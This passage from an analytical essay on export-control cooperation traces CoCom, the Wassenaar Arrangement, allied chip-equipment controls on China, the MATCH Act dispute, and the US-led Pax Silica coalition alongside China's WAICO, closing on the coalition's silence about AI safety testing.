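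Uneven compliance caused resentment too. In 1962 Washington tried to slow a Soviet oil pipeline by stopping allied sales of wide steel pipe. It worked through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. German firms lost the business. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

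CoCom also had trouble detecting cheating. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* treats the case as a sign of weaknesses in CoCom itself and recommends ways to strengthen the controls.

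Even so, CoCom lasted 44 years. Its members' main advantage was that they had little to gain by leaving. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West, so Western firms lost few customers to strict controls. China is now one of the largest markets for chipmaking machines, which makes *T*, the gain from leaving, much bigger.

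After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to disband it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was meant to limit the spread of conventional weapons and dual-use goods generally rather than to contain one bloc. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997), 28 countries reached agreement on it in December 1995 and adopted its founding document in July 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia.

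Wassenaar meets more of the six conditions than CoCom did. It publishes its lists and has a written founding document and a permanent secretariat. But it controls much less, because each member alone decides whether to approve a sale. Members must agree unanimously to change the lists, and since the invasion of Ukraine Russia has made clear that it will block changes, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. One member can therefore stop everyone from updating the rules, whereas CoCom's unanimity rule let members stop one another's exports. The existing lists remain in place, and many countries still base their national controls on them.

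### Controls on chipmaking machines since 2022

The United States could not use the Wassenaar Arrangement to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, so it first acted alone, barring American firms on 7 October 2022 from selling such machines to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. This was a considerable risk, because Dutch and Japanese companies could now hope to sell to China without American competition, and those sales might have paid for the research needed to replace the American machines. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace them alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

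In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American controls on chip technology exports to China. They would not replace the sales American firms had given up, and they would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines. Some officials preferred to call the deal an understanding, and the three governments did not publish its terms, partly to give China less reason to retaliate. The secrecy probably made it easier to agree, but it also left each government free to give a different account of what it had promised.

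Dutch law was an obstacle to tighter export controls. The Wassenaar list covered only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch had not let ASML sell to China since 2019. To go further without a vote in parliament, the Dutch government could use an EU rule on goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS thinks this is one reason Washington kept stressing that China uses advanced chips in supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, published in 2026, says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls that go beyond Wassenaar. That seems too strong, since in 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation behind extreme ultraviolet.

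The core of the deal has held, and the Dutch have tightened their rules twice more. They took over licensing of some deep ultraviolet machines in September 2024 and began controlling certain measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes the change as a way to ensure that ASML applies for licences in The Hague instead of Washington, although the rules closely follow American ones. The Dutch government has been more willing to give up sales than control over licensing.

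Sales to China of the machines that stayed legal grew fast. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, and use some of them to make AI chips. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

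The largest gap between American and allied export controls is in servicing. American toolmakers may not maintain machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The Biden administration was already asking the Dutch to end this servicing in 2024, according to Fortune's *U.S. widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Many in Washington think allies are profiting from American restraint. Europeans can answer that the United States lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up more of its business there. Each side can believe the other broke the bargain first, and because no text of the bargain has been published, neither can easily prove it.

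The *MATCH Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026, would write the existing American controls into statute, so that no president could drop them alone, and would require allies to match them, including the ban on servicing. The original bill gave allies 150 days to comply, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, but the period now under discussion is reportedly eight months. If allies did not comply, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology.

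A servicing ban could work, because Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It would also hurt the Dutch. ASML's finance chief expects it to cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, or €4.6–4.9 billion on 2025 sales. The bill's supporters rely on the threat of American enforcement to get the Dutch to cooperate. Compensation for part of the loss would raise the Dutch payoff from cooperating (*R*), while the threat only lowers their payoff from defecting (*T*). Keohane cites experiments in which threats and rewards together produced more cooperation than persuasion alone, so the threat is not a mistake in itself, but the Dutch object partly to its form.

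The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November and wants to keep deciding case by case. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls rather than have them imposed, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. When European officials raised their concerns with the White House, it reportedly replied that the bill was Congress's idea. An ally that negotiates with one branch of the American government therefore can't be sure what the other will do. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that the Dutch have meanwhile joined Pax Silica despite the dispute.

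The American government has also lost some of its ability to negotiate. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost experts who worked on earlier agreements. Without such experts, a government learns less about what its partners can accept. Congress is due to decide within weeks whether to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law.

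### Japan's 2019 controls on chip materials for South Korea

Japan and South Korea are both American allies and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they had no agreement guaranteeing chip supplies between them. South Korean chipmakers relied on Japan listing their country as a trusted destination, which let exporters get a single licence covering many shipments.

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate men it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. In July 2019 it began to require a separate licence, which could take up to 90 days, for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and a fluorinated plastic used in displays. The following month it removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Japan cited weaknesses in South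 Korea's export controls and denied that it was retaliating. Few in Seoul believed this, because Japan had not published any standard that South Korea had failed to meet.

South Korea took Japan off its own trusted list, complained to the World Trade Organization, and announced that it would leave a pact for sharing military intelligence with Japan. It reversed that decision in November 2019, hours before the pact was due to expire, after heavy American pressure. The trade dispute continued until March 2023, when a new South Korean government proposed that a Korean foundation pay the compensation. Japan then lifted the special licences and South Korea dropped its complaint. Each country had restored the other's trusted status by that summer.

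Supply held up better than trust because Japan approved enough shipments to keep South Korean factories running. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride still lost business they wanted to keep, while the photoresist trade survived largely because South Korean firms had no other suppliers.

Japan and South Korea did not punish each other permanently, so the model's assumption of permanent punishment is too harsh. Cooperation can be worthwhile without it. With the payoffs used earlier and no outside risk of collapse, two years of lost cooperation are enough to outweigh the gain from withdrawing. With a 20% yearly risk of collapse, it takes three. Japan and South Korea took three years and eight months to end their dispute, mainly because it was about a court judgment that trade officials had no power to change. An appeal procedure for export licences could have dealt with the stated reason for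 the controls, but probably not with the real one.

### Whether power does the work

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and interests of states, can argue that institutions aren't needed to explain any of these cases. In their view, allies cooperate when a dominant state wants them to, and the institution merely records the result. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school, held that the national interest prevails whenever it conflicts with an international body's aims.

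The history of CoCom supports much of this argument. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that American interest held the committee together. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion, and a law allowed Washington to stop aid to countries that sold forbidden goods. West Germany obeyed the pipe embargo because Washington had more political leverage over it than over Britain or Japan. American pressure saved the intelligence pact between Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands joined the chip controls only after Washington pressed it to. Keohane accepts part of the argument, pointing out that weak states often join arrangements because stronger ones have left them with worse alternatives, and that such arrangements need not be good for the world.

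American aid cannot explain why CoCom lasted so long. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East, about $2.5 billion, was larger than American aid, yet CoCom continued for another 39 years. The United States never stopped aid under its law. In 1979 German, French and Japanese officials complained about CoCom at length but still wanted to keep it, partly because it gave them a regular way to find out what the others were selling. This fits Keohane's claim that an institution is easier to maintain than to create, since its members already have contacts and routines that would be hard to replace.

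A shared enemy is a better realist explanation of CoCom than American money. All the members feared the Soviet Union, and they closed CoCom a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. If routines and information had been enough, CoCom might have survived by choosing new targets. Wassenaar, its replacement, kept the lists and meetings but gave up the power to stop a sale. Institutions seem to have made cooperation easier and longer-lasting while the members agreed on whom to guard against, but did not create that agreement.

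The two recent cases suggest that institutions still matter within those limits. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were all allied with the United States and worried about China. The Dutch have mostly kept to the 2023 understanding, under which they run their own licensing system and American officials consult them regularly. Japan and South Korea had no comparable arrangement for chip materials, and a dispute over another issue disrupted that trade. Two cases cannot prove the point, especially as Washington cared more about keeping chipmaking machines from China than about chemicals going to South Korea.

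Realism also offers allies little reassurance when the dominant state itself is tempted to withdraw. Several allies already act as if that risk has grown. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Tech & American Isolationism* (July 2025) describes the EU building up its own arms industry to buy less from America, and Japan and South Korea seeking a trade agreement with China. The MATCH Act would bind future presidents to keep restricting China but not to keep supplying the Netherlands or Japan. A law that did both would give allies something in return for the sales they lose. If the United States instead enforces its rules through the American parts in ASML's machines, ASML will have a reason to design those parts out, which would leave Washington less able to enforce the next agreement.

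## Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is the largest current attempt to build an AI supply chain among countries that trust one another. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on China for minerals, chips and advanced manufacturing. Its members have much lighter obligations than CoCom's members did. Each keeps its own export rules, and none can veto another's sales.

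### What the members signed

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The governments agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", find reliable suppliers, and cooperate on investment security, unfair trade practices and the enforcement of their own technology rules. They also say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, including frontier models. The declaration is non-binding, as Australian Mining noted at the time.

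Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines in the spring. The European Union signed on 23 June. Two days later, at a summit in Washington, the State Department announced nine new parties, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories in August, and The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in a Hong Kong newspaper, counted 26 in November. The totals may differ because the Netherlands joined as a partner days after the launch but did not sign.

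On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprinted in full. The signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration mostly defines terms, and its definitions of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" do not name China. The first covers goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The second covers ports, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

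The ten governments also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policies; AI use in key industries; supply-chain cooperation; "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs; and AI security and resilience. Officials discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so the earliest results would come around May 2027.

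The EU did not sign in San Francisco, and neither did Panama or the Philippines, which are due to host the coalition's best-known projects. They may simply not have attended, since the State Department called the event a Founders Retreat.

The San Francisco text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the December text used "artificial intelligence". *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Trump administration adopted the new term in an executive order in September. AI researchers usually use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the American government now applies it to the whole industry. A footnote says that the term means artificial intelligence for some participants, but doesn't define it for the others.

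### What has money behind it

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, divided the work into membership, policy and projects in remarks that the Hudson Institute published early in 2026. Membership is well ahead of the projects:

| Project | What the US government announced | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain mapping | A task for members from the launch | Ten members agreed definitions of what to protect |
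| Investor group and Pax Silica Fund | $250 million from the United States, alongside foreign funds | No public confirmation that the State Department had paid anything out |
| Customs system in Panama | Up to $50 million | Bidding closed in August, with no confirmed winner |
| Industrial zone in the Philippines | 4,000 acres north of Manila | No final agreement |
| Foundry School | Courses on AI and manufacturing with Stanford University | Under way |

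A shared supply-chain map would show which allied suppliers depend on the same Chinese refinery, but it would also expose each member's weakest points to the others.

Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reported that the fund would bring together investors with up to $1 trillion under management, including Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. That figure counts everything the investors manage, most of which they will spend on other things. The US contribution of $250 million would equal one four-thousandth of it. E&E News' *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium* instead described the $1 trillion as an amount the group aims to raise. Helberg said taking part was voluntary.

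Even that share is uncertain. The State Department said in March that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Bureaucracy Times searched public records but could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

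The evidence about funding for the Panama pilot is firmer. The US State Department's call for bids, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), names an existing source, a fund for international technology security that Congress has already financed. This makes the pilot more likely to go ahead than a project that needs new money. It also suggests that part of the Pax Silica Fund is older funding under a new name.

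The Panama project would collect the cargo data that importers and carriers already file with customs, along with optional documents such as invoices. AI software would look for discrepancies, then compare x-ray images and photographs of the cargo with its description. Shippers that pass could join a register of trusted companies and use a "Fast Lane" through customs. A digitally signed log would record each handover from freight depot to destination port, making later tampering detectable. The department presents the system as an alternative to a competitor's logistics platform, presumably China's, that it considers insecure.

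Bidding closed on 20 August, and the department expected work to start on 30 September. At the beginning of September, the US embassy in Panama said that the system did not yet exist and that officials were evaluating bids, according to La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026). Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner by 17 November, though it cautions that this does not prove there was none. The $50 million also covers more than headlines implied. Officials told bidders in the US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) that it would fund both Panama and a second phase in other countries.

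The Philippine zone, at New Clark City, is the most ambitious project and the least settled. Companies there could pay no tax for up to seven years and reduced taxes for up to 20 more, and could lease land for 99 years, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), a critical report. The site is near large reserves of nickel, cobalt and copper. But Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said on 20 November "there is no deal yet", responding to protests by students, environmental groups and Indigenous organisations. Opponents fear that the zone will displace farmers and the Aeta, an Indigenous people, and draw the country further into the US-China rivalry. Marcos promised that the site would have no data centres, according to SunStar's *Marcos*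 (2026).

ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes so far, among them the Foundry School and the Panama pilot. Counting the Panama pilot is generous, since it is still at the call-for-bids stage and has not produced a working customs system. The coalition is only a year old, and refineries and factories take several years to build, so a fair early test would be whether governments have signed contracts for them. Pax Silica has made little progress by that measure.

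### Disputes among members and partners

India was absent from the launch, although it has a growing chip industry and other technology partnerships with the United States. Indian commentators and opposition politicians asked why. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers saw the group as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. India signed ten weeks after the founding members, so the exclusion did little practical harm.

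Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* lists it as a participant that has not signed. The likely reason is diplomatic, since most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan may still be able to join projects, as the State Department's call for bids names it among the "countries and economies" that could use the customs system. But it could not cite membership if the members made a decision that affected its chipmakers.

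In the Netherlands, some officials and industry representatives worried in June that membership would mean further limits on ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to China. The declaration does not require any, because members agreed only to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies". The pressure on ASML comes instead from the US Congress and the MATCH Act, and Dutch membership has not shielded the company from it.

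Critics elsewhere in the EU feared that joining would weaken the bloc's control over its export rules and chip policy, while supporters expected more resilient supply chains. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe is partly to blame because its lack of a coherent industrial policy for semiconductors reduces its bargaining power. The text the EU signed does not change its legal powers. The greater risk is what each government might concede bilaterally, as the Dutch have found.

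The sharpest dispute was over legal arrangements in the Philippine zone. On 18 May Joshua Bingcang, president of the Philippine agency that owns the site, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused both requests. A week later Helberg denied seeking immunity, saying that his earlier remarks had been "taken out of context" and that Washington only wanted legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson later declined to directly address the difference between the two accounts.

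Both accounts may be partly true, because Manila could have understood a request for American commercial courts as a request for American law. Either way, the episode shows a weakness of relying on trusted partners for supply. The United States wants factories abroad that it can rely on as if they were at home, and a host country can reasonably object to giving it that much control.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

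China launched a counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026, with its seat in Shanghai and 29 founding members. The Standard says it has since grown to 37 members, mostly developing countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. WAICO's slogan is "AI for All", and it says it is concerned that Western companies could monopolise the technology. Pax Silica mainly aims to secure supply, while WAICO mainly seeks access to AI and a say in the rules.

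Pax Silica and WAICO are rivals, but some countries work with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore reportedly does too. Kazakhstan is also due to host a Pax Silica industrial zone. Indonesia and Vietnam belong to WAICO, and the State Department lists both as possible users of its customs system. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of cooperating with China on AI in health care and manufacturing.

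The day after the signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI. The overlap in membership is some evidence against her description, and against the view that the world has already split into two technology blocs. Countries that belong to both groups can keep buying from both sides, but that becomes harder if Washington makes access to US chips depend on avoiding Chinese systems, as it already has with the United Arab Emirates.

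### Whether the coalition is built to last

Pax Silica makes a start on some of the six conditions for lasting cooperation and has nothing on the others.

Neither declaration requires members to report what they sell or to whom. The working groups, which are still only proposals, could supply some of this information, because officials who meet regularly learn a good deal about one another's policies.

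Pax Silica's declarations are public, which is an improvement on the 2023 understanding about chipmaking machines, whose terms are still secret. But the members have not published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, or a performance level at which a chip or model becomes sensitive. Each government will decide for itself which advantages are "meaningful" and which actors are "hostile".

Members have no right to notice or appeal. In June 2026, a US order against Anthropic shut out users in every member country, six months after the founding members had agreed to try to give one another access to AI technology. The EU signed while the order was in force. The US robot rule of July also gives members no preference.

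The Panama system comes closest to verifying origin. The State Department wants it to eventually follow goods from the mine to the final user. Shipping papers and x-rays can show that a crate holds the motors its label describes, but not where the rare earths in their magnets came from. Refiners and magnet makers would also have to enter data to establish that, and many of them are Chinese.

Neither declaration compensates a country that gives up sales. The $250 million fund would replace only about a twentieth of the yearly revenue that ASML expects to lose if the MATCH Act ends its servicing work in China. Some of the gains go to the United States. Only American organisations could bid for the Panama project, and the State Department describes the coalition as "generating multi-billion dollar deals for U.S. companies". This gives Washington a reason to stay in the coalition, but leaves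 allies with less reason to make sacrifices.

No law establishes the coalition, so a new American administration could drop it without a vote in Congress. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, according to Bureaucracy Times, but the request is in explanatory material and has no legal force.

These weaknesses are partly a result of the coalition's fast growth. A treaty with reporting duties and compensation would have taken years to negotiate, and many of the present members might have stayed out. The Lowy Institute calls the coalition "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" and argues that this vagueness gives Australia a chance to shape what follows. That argument is reasonable for the next year or so, while the working groups are still forming.

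### Whether its remit includes safety research

Neither declaration mentions AI safety research or the testing of models for dangerous abilities. The closest phrase in the December text is a recognition that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity. The San Francisco text refers to the misuse of sensitive technologies, but as a national security threat that members should prevent by guarding access.

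Judging by the retreat, the proposed group on AI security and resilience will focus on protecting AI systems from attackers. The Emirati delegate discussed security for AI models there with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. Such security protects a model from thieves and hackers, but safety work also has to determine whether the model itself will do harm.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a related AI Opportunity Statement, committing to pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said that whoever builds capacity fastest, rather than whoever regulates first, will shape the future of AI, as Mussa (2026) reports in *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica*.

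Other governments also prioritize capacity. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a United Nations dialogue on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The omission would matter less if another forum protected safety researchers' access to models. Seven of the ten members of the international network of AI testing bodies also belong to Pax Silica. They already develop test methods through the network, but it has no power over access. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, although Britain had signed the founding declaration. Access for allied testers would fit the proposed security group, since testing a model's hacking ability also helps identify what defenders need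 to protect.
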